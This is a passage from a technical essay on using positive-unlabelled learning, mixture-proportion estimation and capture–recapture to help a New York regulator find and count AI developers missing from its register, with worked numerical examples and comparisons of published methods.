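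The screen might also remove a developer whose accounts nobody has linked, or one that has just begun a training run. The entities it removes would have been of very little use for training the classifier. A classifier trained with only small customers as negatives will learn that developers use a lot of chips. It needs to learn how a developer differs from a company that uses 8,000 chips to run a chatbot, so its negatives must include such companies.

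### Sampling the unlabelled set repeatedly

If an unlabelled entity is used as a negative in training, the classifier may simply learn to score it low, which is a serious problem when the entity is one of the four missing developers. Mordelet and Vert avoid this in *A bagging SVM to learn from positive and unlabeled examples* (2010) by training many classifiers. Each one learns to distinguish all the positives from a small random sample of the unlabelled entities, then scores only the unlabelled entities outside that sample. An entity's final score is the average of its scores from the classifiers that didn't train on it.

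Mordelet and Vert also had a statistical reason for sampling. Some samples contain fewer hidden positives than others and so produce better classifiers, and averaging takes advantage of this variation. This benefit hardly matters for the register, because they suggest samples about as large as the positive set, and a sample of eight from the 9,992 unlabelled entities would contain a missing developer only about once in 300 draws.

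Small samples have a worse drawback here. Suppose 30 of the unlabelled entities run large chatbots or similar services. A random sample of eight has a 2.4% chance of including one of them. Over 35 rounds, the number Mordelet and Vert used for small samples, about one classifier would be trained with any of them as a negative, and the rest would probably give them high scores. If the regulator first cut the table to 300 heavy users, nearly 60% of the samples would include at least one. So screening and sampling probably work better together than either does alone.

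Mordelet and Vert, unusually, tested their method with very few positives. When they searched for newsgroup articles on a given topic, all the methods did about equally well. With fewer than 20 known positives, a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the positives and ignores the unlabelled data, had the highest average, though the difference was not significant. A regulator might therefore do as well by measuring how close each entity is to the registered developers.

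Their other test, whose dimensions are closer to the register's, had the opposite result. They looked for genes that a given protein controls among 4,345 bacterial genes with 445 measurements each, using proteins with at least eight known targets. The methods that used the unlabelled genes did significantly better than those that ignored them. Two tests aren't enough to tell which result would hold for AI developers, so a regulator should try both approaches.

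Methods like these usually give the few positives extra weight. *A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014) gives a common rule, in which the positives together count as much as the unlabelled cases in the training set. Under this rule, if the regulator trained on the whole table at once, misclassifying one registered developer would count as much as misclassifying 1,249 unlabelled entities, so one unusual developer could shift the boundary a lot. Weighting also inflates the scores, so the formula that converted a score of 0.4 into a one-in-three chance no longer applies.

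### Estimating the errors on non-developers indirectly

The remaining family of methods changes what training minimises. Training normally reduces the classifier's average loss, which grows as its scores get further from the right answers. The regulator can't calculate this average directly because it has no confirmed non-developers. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) builds on earlier researchers' workaround for this problem.

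Let π be the share of developers among all entities in the records, which is 12/10,000 in the example. Let R_p⁺ be the average loss on registered developers when the right answer is "developer", and R_p⁻ their average loss if the right answer were "non-developer". Let R_u⁻ be the average loss over all 10,000 entities if every one were a non-developer. The total loss is then:

R = π·R_p⁺ + (R_u⁻ − π·R_p⁻)

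R_u⁻ is too large because it penalises the classifier for giving real developers high scores. Subtracting π·R_p⁻ removes that penalty, using the registered developers to stand in for all 12. The bracket therefore estimates the classifier's loss on the non-developers. Under SCAR the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any fixed classifier.

With a flexible model, such as a large neural network, the estimated loss can fall below zero during training, which is impossible for a real loss. Suppose the model memorises the eight registered developers and scores everyone else close to zero. If each registrant contributes a loss of L when treated as a non-developer, the total over the whole table is 8L. The formula then subtracts 12L, for 12 developers, which leaves −4L. Worse, the model can keep lowering the estimate by becoming more confident about the eight companies it has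 memorised, without learning anything about the others.

The correction by Kiryo and colleagues doesn't let the bracket fall below zero:

R = π·R_p⁺ + max(0, R_u⁻ − π·R_p⁻)

In one test, a neural network learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. Its error on new images rose during training without the correction, but stayed low with it and ended below that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with true labels. The correction made no difference for a simple linear model because the estimate never went negative.

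The correction solves only part of the problem for the register. A model that has memorised the eight registrants now has a loss of about zero. A model that also gives high scores to the four missing developers has a total of 12L − 12L, so its loss is about zero too. The training loss therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, although only the second is useful. Kiryo and colleagues worked with 100 to 1,000 labelled positives, in datasets where 40% to 50% of all cases were positive, so their results don't show how the correction performs with eight positives in 10,000.

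A regulator using such software must also check which share of positives the software expects. The figure of 12/10,000 is right if the eight registered developers stay in the pool that the software treats as unlabelled. If the regulator takes them out, the share falls to 4/9,992, about a third as large. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls this a label shift and proposes a calibration so that algorithms built for the two settings can be compared fairly.

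### Memorising eight companies

Having so few labelled examples hurts all these methods, and having many columns makes the problem worse. A regulator could easily produce hundreds of columns by recording chip-hours for every month, provider and type of chip. Suppose that 200 of them are irrelevant yes-or-no features, each true of half the entities. The chance that all eight registered developers have the same value for any one of these features is 1 in 128, so they will probably all match on one or two of them. The classifier cannot distinguish these coincidences from a real characteristic of developers.

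A flexible model can learn a separate description of each registered company, such as "32,000 chips, one provider in Oregon, reserved from March". It will then recognise all eight registrants but miss the four unregistered developers it was supposed to find. The registrants' scores may show that this has happened. If SCAR holds and c is about 2/3, they shouldn't be as high as 0.99, because about a third of the developers with similar records should be unregistered.

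Collecting more unlabelled records won't make up for the shortage of labelled examples. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that in the worst case a learner needs at least ln(1/4δ)/(64ε²) labelled positives, however many unlabelled cases it has, where ε is how close its error rate must come to the best achievable and δ is the chance of failing. With δ = 5%, the minimum is about 10 for ε = 5% and about 250 for ε = 1%. Even a 1% margin would be too loose to help a regulator, because a classifier that called all 10,000 entities non-developers would have an error rate of only 0.12%. Real data may well be easier than the worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee that eight examples are enough.

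*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence. It compares methods for finding positives whose labels had been hidden, using 14 public datasets in which between 1% and 14% of cases were positive. It measures success by PR-AUC, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. With full labels, a standard tree-based method reached 0.65. The table gives the results when the labelled positives were selected at random.

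| Method | PR-AUC, a quarter of positives labelled | PR-AUC, three quarters labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, uncorrected estimator | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Neural network, non-negative estimator | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Boosted trees, unlabelled treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Boosted trees, non-negative estimator | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Boosted trees, Zavitsanos and Paliouras's estimator | 0.52 | 0.60 |
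| Random forest designed for PU data | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The neural networks were barely better than chance at ranking a positive above a negative, and the non-negative correction didn't help them. The same estimator worked far better with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Zavitsanos and Paliouras chose not to tune the methods, so the networks could perhaps have done better, but a regulator with eight examples couldn't tune them much. Their own estimator gives extra weight to the positives that the model finds hardest. Its advantage was clearest when only a quarter of the positives had labels and those that resembled negatives were the most likely to be unlabelled. In that case its PR-AUC was 0.50, against 0.45 for the random forest.

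Elkan and Noto showed that treating unlabelled cases as negative should produce the right ranking, but their proof assumes that g is the true probability of having a label. A flexible model with few labels can instead learn the hidden positives individually as negatives, which probably explains why the trees trained this way scored poorly.

Some of these datasets had as few labelled positives as New York's register might. By the paper's figures, the one with the fewest had about three for training. But the published averages cover all 14 datasets, and even in the most imbalanced dataset, the share of positives was about eight times that in the 10,000-entity example. If the regulator first screened the table down to 300 heavy users, positives would make up 4% of it, which is within the range tested.

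Zavitsanos and Paliouras also tried their method on misstatements in American companies' accounts, where about 1% of reports were positive and investigators hadn't yet discovered many of those. They measured R-precision, which is the fraction of correct entries in a list as long as the number of true cases. A neural network that treated undiscovered cases as negative scored 17.6%, and the same design with their estimator scored 19.1%. This small improvement suggests that choosing a PU method matters less than having records that distinguish the two groups.

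### Testing with one registrant left out

A classifier that has memorised the registered developers will look perfect if the regulator tests it on them. The regulator should therefore remove one registrant, train on the other seven, and see where the removed company ranks among the 9,992 unlabelled entities, then repeat this for each registrant. If five of the eight companies rank in the top 25, the estimated recall for a list of 25 is 5/8, or 63%. As Bekker and Davis explain in their survey, under the SCAR assumption the regulator can estimate recall from labelled positives alone, but not precision.

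Eight trials leave recall very uncertain. With five successes, its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%. Even if all eight companies ranked in the top 25, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 63%.

The company left out must not influence the training, or the test will overstate how well the method works. The regulator has to choose features and settings again each time without using that company's row. It should also remove any affiliates it failed to merge into the entity, since a subsidiary left in the table could reveal the answer. Mordelet and Vert took a similar precaution with bacterial genes, keeping groups that switch on together on the same side of the split between training and test data.

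*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* points out that the settings for many published algorithms are chosen using confirmed negatives, which wouldn't exist in practice. Bekker and Davis describe a score that doesn't need them, the square of recall divided by the share of entities flagged. A model that flags 100 of the 10,000 entities and catches six of the eight left-out registrants scores 56. One that flags 20 and catches four scores 125, so the regulator would prefer it. But if the second model had caught only two, it would have scored 31, and the regulator would have preferred the first. With so few registrants, the regulator should compare a handful of simple models chosen in advance rather than search hundreds of settings for the highest score.

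One of the candidates should be a list of entities sorted by the largest number of H100-equivalents they used at once. If this list ranks the left-out registrants as high as the classifier does, the regulator should use the list, which an investigator could also explain to a judge much more easily.

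## Estimating how many developers are unregistered

Counting the unregistered developers is harder than ranking the suspects because the count depends on c, the share of developers that have registered, and the ranking doesn't. With the example's eight registered developers, there are 8/c developers in total, of which 8(1 − c)/c are unregistered.

| Share registered, c | Developers in total | Missing | Hidden share, α |
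|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 67% | 12 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 30% | about 27 | about 19 | 0.19% |

The hidden share, α, is the proportion of unlabelled entities that are developers. A regulator would react very differently to the top and bottom rows. Two missing developers might call for a couple of letters, while nineteen would mean that most of the industry was ignoring the law. Yet the hidden share differs by less than 0.2 percentage points between them, and an estimate that is off by one percentage point is off by 100 entities. (Many papers use α for the developers' share of the whole table instead, which is 0.12% in the example.)

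### Why the records allow several answers

Suppose that four unlabelled entities have records just like those of the registered developers. If all four are developers that haven't filed, c is 67%. If only two are, c is 80%. If none are, and all four are companies that use computing in the same way but have no duty to register, c is 100%. The regulator's table is the same in all three cases.

Jain, White and Trosset (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, show that the problem is generally ill-defined for this reason. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give a short demonstration. Let P_u, P_p and P_n be the distributions of records among unlabelled entities, developers and non-developers. Then:

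P_u = α·P_p + (1 − α)·P_n

Now reclassify some of the hidden developers, a share γ of the unlabelled set, as non-developers:

P_u = (α − γ)·P_p + (1 − α + γ)·P_n′

P_n′ describes the original non-developers together with the reclassified entities. Both equations fit the records perfectly. The regulator could check whether P_n or P_n′ was right if it had a sample of confirmed non-developers, but it has none.

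The records set an upper limit on the number of unregistered developers, provided that registered developers are typical of all developers (the SCAR assumption). If half of all developers have a certain kind of record and only two unlabelled entities have it, there can't be more than about four unregistered developers. *DEDPUL* (Ivanov, 2019) gives the upper limit on the share of unlabelled entities that are developers as the smallest value of f_u(x)/f_p(x) over all possible records x, where f_u and f_p measure how common x is among unlabelled entities and among developers. Any share from zero up to this limit fits the data.

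Without SCAR, the data no longer set even an upper limit on the number of unregistered developers. Ivanov shows that if the chance of registering can vary freely with a company's records, the data are always consistent with every unlabelled entity being a developer. Ruling out the implausible conclusion that 9,992 companies secretly trained frontier models therefore requires outside knowledge.

### Assumptions that pick one answer

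Researchers get a single figure by assuming that the true hidden share is at the ceiling, which for the register means as many missing developers as the records allow. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, rank the common versions of this assumption from strongest to weakest and note that they all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low label frequency. Regulators and newspapers that use the figure to argue about whether a law is working should know that the assumption itself pushes the estimate up.

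The strongest version of the assumption is that the classes do not overlap, meaning no non-developer has records like a developer's. If this were true, the regulator could pick out the unregistered developers and count them. Bekker and Davis think it is unlikely to hold in practice, and a single company running a chatbot on 32,000 well-connected chips might violate it.

A weaker assumption is that some region of the data contains only positives. Perhaps only developers hold more than 30,000 chips in one fast-networked cluster for about 90 days and then release them. Within that region, the share of entities that have registered equals c. If six entities are in the region and four have registered, c is 4/6, which gives the correct total of 12 developers. But if one of the two unregistered entities is a drug company, the true rate in the region is 4/5, which would lower the total to 10 and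 the number of unregistered developers from four to two.

Irreducibility is weaker still. It requires that the distribution of the negatives is not a mixture that contains the distribution of the positives. Non-developers may resemble developers in every part of the data, as long as they become vanishingly rare compared with developers for some kinds of record.

New York's exemptions make even this doubtful. A company that keeps its models out of the state is exempt, but its purchase records may look exactly like a registered developer's. If the table includes three such companies, a perfect estimator would report seven missing developers instead of four.

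The regulator couldn't easily check whether irreducibility holds. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, say that it is generally difficult to verify and that no studies exist on how to do so. Garg and colleagues say that even when irreducibility holds, an estimate may approach the right answer arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

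### Averaging the scores of held-out developers

Elkan and Noto's estimator uses c, the ceiling on the classifier's score g. If the classes don't overlap, each developer's records show with certainty that it is a developer, so it should score exactly c. The regulator would score each registered developer with a classifier trained without it, as when estimating recall, and estimate c as the average score. If the average is 0.667, dividing the eight registered developers by it gives 12 developers in total, four of them unregistered.

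Overlap lowers the average score. If developers' records indicate, on average, only a 75% chance that they are developers, the scores average 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.5. The regulator would then conclude that half of all developers had registered and that eight had not.

Poor calibration can distort the estimate much more. A classifier trained on seven positives among 10,000 entities may give very low scores to any company outside its training data. If the left-out developers score 0.05 on average, the formula gives 160 developers, 152 of them missing. Bekker and Davis describe a variant that uses the highest score in the data instead of the average, and so needs only a region of pure positives. But the same classifier could easily have memorised a registered developer and scored it 0.99, in which case the variant would give practically no missing developers.

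### Comparing the densities of the scores

DEDPUL, Ivanov's method, doesn't need calibrated scores. It looks at how common each score is among registered developers and among unlabelled entities:

1. Train a classifier to separate the two groups, and score every entity with a version of the classifier that did not train on it.
2. Estimate a smooth density curve for the registered developers' scores and another for the unlabelled entities' scores.
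3. Divide the first curve by the second to get a ratio r for each score, and smooth the result.
4. Guess a hidden share α, and give each unlabelled entity a probability of α × r, capped at 1.
5. Use the average of these probabilities as the new guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

For example, suppose scores can only be high or low. Six of the eight registered developers score high, as do 13 unlabelled entities, of which three are unregistered developers and ten are companies that resemble developers. A high score is about 576 times as common among registered developers as among unlabelled entities, and a low score is about a quarter as common.

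If α starts at 100%, every high scorer gets a probability of 1 and every low scorer gets 0.25, so the average is about 25%. The next two rounds give 6.4% and 1.7%, and the estimate settles at 0.17%, or 17 missing developers, when the true number is four. The estimate equals the ceiling, 13 ÷ (6/8) ≈ 17, which the ten similar companies have raised.

Finer scores might separate some of these companies from the developers and lower the ceiling. But the density curve for registered developers would then be smoothed from just eight points, so its shape would depend heavily on how much smoothing the regulator chose.

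Ivanov also found that the guesses sometimes fall to zero, for example when the hidden share is extremely low. DEDPUL then tries possible shares spaced 0.1 percentage points apart. In a table of this size, each step is ten entities, so this fallback can't give an answer of four. The real datasets Ivanov used had hidden shares of at least 5% and between 100 and 1,000 labelled positives. The lowest share in the artificial data was 1%, which is 25 times the share in the example.

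### Finding the best bin

Garg and colleagues' best-bin method looks for a cut-off high enough that only developers score above it. For each cut-off, it divides the share of unlabelled entities above it by the share of held-out positives above it. The smaller this ratio, the fewer non-developers there probably are in the top group, or bin.

The table shows some invented results for the example, using the scores that the eight registered developers got when left out of the training.

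| Cut-off | Registered developers above it | Unlabelled entities above it | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 of 8 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate | 6 of 8 | 13 | 17 |
| Strict | 4 of 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Very strict | 1 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The strict cut-off gives the right answer because both unlabelled entities above it are unregistered developers. At the very strict cut-off, the top bin contains only one entity, a registered developer, which could easily happen by chance. The regulator can't tell which row is right.

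*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies the method to a medical problem and describes it as simply taking the smallest ratio. That rule would select the bottom row, giving an estimate that no developers are unregistered. The original algorithm guards against this kind of error by adding a margin of error to each ratio before comparing them. The margin grows as fewer held-out positives remain above the cut-off.

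With eight registered developers, this protection is far too strong. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.54 when all eight are above the cut-off and 0.62 when seven are, while all the ratios in the table are below 0.01. The algorithm would therefore use the loose cut-off and report 60 missing developers. A stricter cut-off would be eligible only if the lowest-scoring registered developer ranked below roughly 800 unlabelled entities.

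Garg and colleagues prove that their estimate converges on the true share if a pure bin exists. At 95% confidence, their theorem requires at least nine held-out positives in the best case, where all developers score above the ideal cut-off, and at least 18 if only half do. New York's first register may list fewer than nine developers, which would be too few to meet this requirement.

### How large the errors are

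Garg and colleagues compared these estimators on images and film reviews, with half of the unlabelled cases positive. Hirose and colleagues ran a newer comparison on measurements of items such as wine and beans, with hidden shares of 20%, 50% and 70%. They broke irreducibility by moving a fifth of the positives into the negative class. Exempt companies would break it in a similar way. The table gives the range of average errors across datasets and models, in percentage points, and converts the smallest error in each row into a number of entities in the register example.

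| Estimator | Garg and colleagues | Hirose and colleagues | Smallest error, out of 9,992 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan and Noto | 2.8 to 37.2 | 6.3 to 11.0 | 280 |
| DEDPUL | 1.6 to 17.0 | 4.3 to 11.7 | 160 |
| Best bin | 1.1 to 17.7 | not tested | 110 |
| Best bin with repeated retraining | 0.3 to 22.5 | not tested | 30 |
| Hirose and colleagues' method | not tested | 1.3 to 5.3 | 130 |

The retraining version alternates between estimating the hidden share and removing that share of the unlabelled cases, starting with the most positive-looking, from the negatives. Its smallest error was 0.3 percentage points, on the very easy task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. Even an error that small would be several times the number of missing developers in the example.

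These conditions were much more favourable than the regulator's. Garg and colleagues had thousands of labelled positives, and they used the true labels to decide when to stop training the first three estimators in the table. Hirose and colleagues had 2,000 labelled positives and altered their data to satisfy their method's assumption.

However, errors measured at a hidden share of 50% may not carry over to a share of 0.04%, where they could well be smaller. In the example, an estimator that always answered "none" would be wrong by only 0.04 percentage points, less than any error in the table, but it would be useless to the regulator. The regulator needs an error that is small relative to the hidden share, and neither comparison tests shares anywhere near 0.04%.

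The method by Hirose and colleagues replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are unrelated within one of the classes. Among non-developers, for example, the length of a reservation might be unrelated to the country of the company's owner. In a mixture of developers and non-developers, the two features would usually appear related, because developers differ from the rest on both. The method estimates the mixing share as the one that would explain this relationship. Its advantage is that it comes with a statistical test of the assumption that doesn't need true labels. But both the test and the estimate need far more data than a register would supply. In artificial data with a hidden share of 20%, a related version of the method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labelled positives, and 4.4 points with 100.

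Other recent work mostly avoids the problem. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) notes that some earlier studies assume the share is known, while others rely on a region of pure positives. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) introduces a new classifier but takes the share as given. It suggests estimating the share, if necessary, with methods from 2015 to 2021.

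Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a model on artificial datasets so that it can classify a new PU dataset in one step, without further fitting. The model ranked cases better on average than four older methods, but it doesn't output the hidden share. A regulator could add up the model's probabilities to get a count. However, the training datasets had at least 100 labelled positives and hidden shares between 10% and 90%, and Liu and colleagues don't guarantee the model's performance outside these limits.

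### What range a regulator could publish

Screening the table down to the 300 heavy users would help more than a better estimator. The four missing developers would then be among 292 unlabelled entities (1.4%), so an error of one percentage point would be about three entities instead of 100. An error of three points would be about nine entities, which is still more than twice the true number.

The small number of developers also creates uncertainty that no estimator can remove. Even if the regulator knew that every developer had a two-in-three chance of registering, eight registrations would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from zero to ten unregistered developers. Eight is the expected number of registrations from 12 developers, but by chance eight could also register out of nine or out of 17.

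In reality, the regulator has to estimate c too. The most defensible estimate is probably the registered share of entities in the region of pure positives, since the regulator can describe that region in plain terms and outsiders can dispute it. Four of the six entities there are registered, which gives a 95% confidence interval for c of about 22% to 96%. Four more registered developers are outside the region, so the interval implies between zero and 14 unregistered developers there. Adding the two unregistered entities inside the region gives a total of between two and 16.

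Even the lower figure holds only if the two unregistered entities in the region are developers, so the lower end should be zero until somebody has investigated them. A regulator could honestly publish a range of zero to about 16 missing developers among the entities in its records, along with the assumptions that registered developers are typical and that the region contains no one else. Publishing only the number four would be misleading, even though it is correct in this example.

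This range is too wide to tell whether compliance is good or whether it is improving from year to year. It might still be useful for planning, because an office that has to be ready for up to 16 cases needs only a few investigators.

### Comparing two lists

A regulator could also estimate the number without the classifier, by comparing the register with a second list of developers. Ecologists use this approach, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If five-sixths of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about five-sixths of the fish in the lake.

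Here the register is the first catch. Suppose that a second list, perhaps compiled from public announcements of large models, has six companies that meet New York's test, and five of them are on the register. The estimated number of developers is:

8 × 6 / 5 = 9.6

This implies one or two missing developers, when there are really four.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a company no more or less likely to be on the other. If that were true, about two-thirds of the six companies on the second list would be registered, as two-thirds of all developers are. The overlap would then be four, and 8 × 6 / 4 gives the correct total of 12. The overlap is five because the same traits put a company on both lists. For example, a laboratory with a famous product and a large legal department both announces its models and registers.

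The two lists together contain nine companies, so three developers are on neither. One of them might rent its chips through a reseller and sell its model privately to a few clients. Companies like this don't change the sizes of the lists (eight and six) or the overlap between them (five), so the formula would still give 9.6 if there were 30 of them instead of three.

A standard correction for small samples gives an estimate of 9.5 developers, with a 95% interval of about 7.8 to 11.2. The interval excludes the true number because it accounts for random variation in which companies appear on the lists, but not for companies that had almost no chance of appearing on either.

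Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the regulator fails to notice that one company on the second list is a subsidiary of a registered developer, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to 12, which happens to be correct. A second list built from tips about companies that haven't filed would contain few registered companies. If only two of its six companies were on the register, the formula would give 24 developers.

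The choice of second list therefore matters more than the arithmetic. The European Union's list is a poor one, because a company that notifies the European Commission probably also registers in New York. Its compute threshold is also a tenth of New York's. A list drawn from export or data-centre records would depend less on whether a company is willing to come forward.

The best second list would be a random one. The regulator could pick 100 of the 300 heavy users at random and investigate each one, so a company's fame or honesty wouldn't affect whether it was included. It would find, on average, one or two of the four missing developers, and would multiply the number it found by three to estimate the total. The estimate would be rough and would cover only companies that appear in the records, but it wouldn't be consistently too low.

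Even a badly chosen second list can identify a specific unregistered developer, which the statistical estimators can't do. In the example, one of the six companies on the list meets the legal test and isn't on the register, so the low end of the regulator's published range rises from zero to one.

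## Registered developers are not a random sample

Most of the scores and estimates so far depend on SCAR, the assumption that every developer is equally likely to register. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls it the most widely used and most restrictive constraint of its kind, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) says it is "seldom met in practice". It can't hold when companies register themselves, because the regulator is looking for the ones that don't.

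### Companies that complied and companies that were caught

Tax authorities have a similar problem, but their known cases are more useful because the classifier learns from firms that broke the law to find others that did the same. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) studied firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, where some evade excise tax. The known positives are firms whose fraud an audit confirmed, and the unlabelled firms are a mixture of honest firms and undetected fraudsters. The known fraudsters may still not be typical, since auditors choose whom to audit and sometimes miss fraud (the model includes a probability for this).

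A classifier for AI developers would learn from companies that obeyed the law to find companies that didn't. Both groups train very large models, which should show up in their chip-hours and networking. They are likely to differ in anything connected with a company's willingness to register.

Several such traits raise the registration propensity, e(x), the chance that a developer with features x registers. A famous laboratory is very likely to file because people would notice its absence. A company that sells a chatbot has already made it public that it trains models, while a trading firm that uses a large model internally may not have. A company with high revenue can afford lawyers who follow New York legislation. It also clearly meets the $500 million test, whereas a company with $510 million might honestly think it doesn't.

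### How three developers disappear from the estimate

In the running example, eight of 12 developers have registered. Suppose all eight are AI laboratories, each of which rents about 32,000 chips for 90 days and spends a large part of its revenue on computing. Of the four missing developers, one is a similar laboratory that is late to register, and three are large industrial companies that will never register. These companies train models on their own chips. Each uses about 8,000 H100s for a year, which is enough for 10^26 operations, and spends perhaps 2% of its revenue on computing.

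Suppose also that no non-developer has records like a laboratory's. An estimator that made no statistical errors would find laboratory-like records for all eight registered developers and one unlabelled entity. Under SCAR, the registered developers are typical of all developers, so all developers must have records like these. The estimator would therefore report one missing developer when there are four, and estimate that 89% of developers (8/9) have registered when the true share is 67%. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't correct either figure.

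The ranking has the same problem. A perfect classifier would give the late laboratory a score of 8/9, and dividing by the estimated c of 8/9 would correctly give a 100% chance that it is a developer. The three industrial companies would score zero, the same as a bank or a film studio, and dividing by any value of c would leave them at zero.

Leaving out each registered laboratory in turn and testing whether the classifier finds it wouldn't reveal this failure. Each of the eight looks like the other seven, so all of them might rank near the top when left out, and the estimated recall would be 100%. Among the four missing developers, the classifier would find only the late laboratory, which would probably have registered after a letter anyway. It would miss the three companies that had no intention of registering, so its recall for the missing developers would be 25%.

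The law's compute threshold provides a partial remedy, because every developer that has completed a 10^26 run must have used a lot of computing. If the regulator sorted entities by total chip-hours, the industrial companies would be near the top, alongside companies that run large chatbots. Sorting by the largest number of chips in use at once would work less well, since the industrial companies use only a quarter as many at a time as the laboratories. Neither method is trained on the registered developers, so the register's bias doesn't affect the rankings.

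### Why reweighting fails when nobody registers

The usual correction gives a registered developer more weight if similar developers seldom register. In the method of Bekker and colleagues, each registered developer counts as 1/e(x) developers, where e(x) is the probability that a developer with characteristics x registers. If half the developers of a certain kind register, each registered one counts as two, and the estimated total is correct on average.

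Weighting can't correct for a kind of developer that never registers, because there is no registered company to give the extra weight to. The classifier's score estimates P(developer | x) × e(x), and if e(x) is zero, the product is zero whether 1% or 100% of the entities with those records are developers. The regulator's data would be the same in both cases, so no method could distinguish them without outside information.

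A very low propensity is nearly as bad. If each of the three industrial companies had a 5% chance of registering, there would be an 86% chance that none did, and the weighted estimate for this group would be zero. If one did register, it would count as 20 developers. The estimates would average three over many hypothetical registers, but the regulator has only one, so its estimate would be far too low or far too high.

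The regulator also has to know the propensity. If it used 2% when the correct figure was 5%, a single registered company would count as 50 developers instead of 20. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *PUe* that the bias can become large when an incorrect propensity is close to zero.

### Estimating the chance of registering

Bekker and colleagues replace SCAR with a weaker assumption called "selected at random" (SAR), under which the chance of registering may depend on a developer's features. Their method jointly fits a model of whether an entity is a developer and a model of whether a developer registers. It starts by treating unlabelled entities as non-developers, then repeatedly re-estimates each one's chance of being a developer and refits both models.

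If f(x) is the chance that an entity is a developer, judging by its records alone, the update is the earlier formula for unregistered entities with e(x) in place of c:

P(developer | x, not registered) = f(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x) · e(x))

Suppose that three unregistered companies each have f(x) = 80% but differ in how likely they would be to register if they were developers.

| Chance of registering if a developer, e(x) | Chance of being a developer, given that it hasn't registered |
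|---|---|
| 95% (a famous company) | 17% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% (an obscure company) | 76% |

Absence from the register is good evidence that a famous company isn't a developer, but much weaker evidence about an obscure one, so the method still counts the obscure company as a possible developer. If the propensities are right, this improves considerably on SCAR, which would treat the three companies alike.

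Bekker and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of text, images and tables, hiding labels according to two or four artificial yes-or-no features. It ranked cases significantly better than two SCAR methods. Its propensity estimates had a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset, and often close to zero, though an error of 0.1 corresponds to being off by about 30 percentage points. The true propensities were between 0.2 and 0.8, so no group of positives was entirely missing from the labelled set. The researchers also gave the method the list of features that influenced the labelling.

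This information matters because the records alone can't separate the two models, for the same reason they can't determine c. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, by Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, shows that infinitely many pairs of models fit the same data, so the method of Bekker and colleagues can produce a wrong pair.

Gerych and colleagues propose two ways to settle on one answer:

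- **The records show for certain who is a developer.** The propensity is then the registered share of entities with the same records. In tests with randomly assigned propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, this method's average error on a set of Yelp reviews was 0.15. The error was 0.21 for the method of Bekker and colleagues and 0.25 for a method that assumed a constant propensity.
- **Developers with clearer records are more likely to register.** The propensity is then proportional to the chance that the records belong to a developer. If the highest score in the table is 0.9, an entity scoring 0.4 has a propensity of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 and a 67% chance of being a developer.

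Both ways require every developer to have some chance of registering. In the example, the first way would correctly estimate the laboratories' propensity as 8/9, but it would treat the three industrial companies as non-developers because nobody with similar records has registered.

The second assumption might hold roughly for honest mistakes, since a company far above the threshold is less likely to overlook its duty than one just above it. Bekker and Davis note in their survey that the ranking stays correct under the looser assumption that the propensity rises with the clarity of the records. But a secretive company might rent 32,000 chips in one cluster for 90 days, leaving very clear records, and still not intend to file.

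Other researchers restrict the mathematical form of the two models. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data can determine both models if each is a logistic regression and their parameters differ. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) adds that this holds only up to swapping the two models. The regulator would get two sets of weights, one describing who trains large models and the other who files with the state, and would have to decide which was which. It could usually tell from the weights on chip-hours, but not from those on revenue, because revenue affects both whether the law applies to a company and whether the company can afford lawyers.

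Wang and colleagues try to make the propensity estimates more stable. They report that the method of Bekker and colleagues can produce estimates that are too low, or that drift towards 1 for every labelled case and 0 for every unlabelled one. Their version penalises such results and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Adding it to the non-negative estimator described earlier raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on data from Alzheimer's research.

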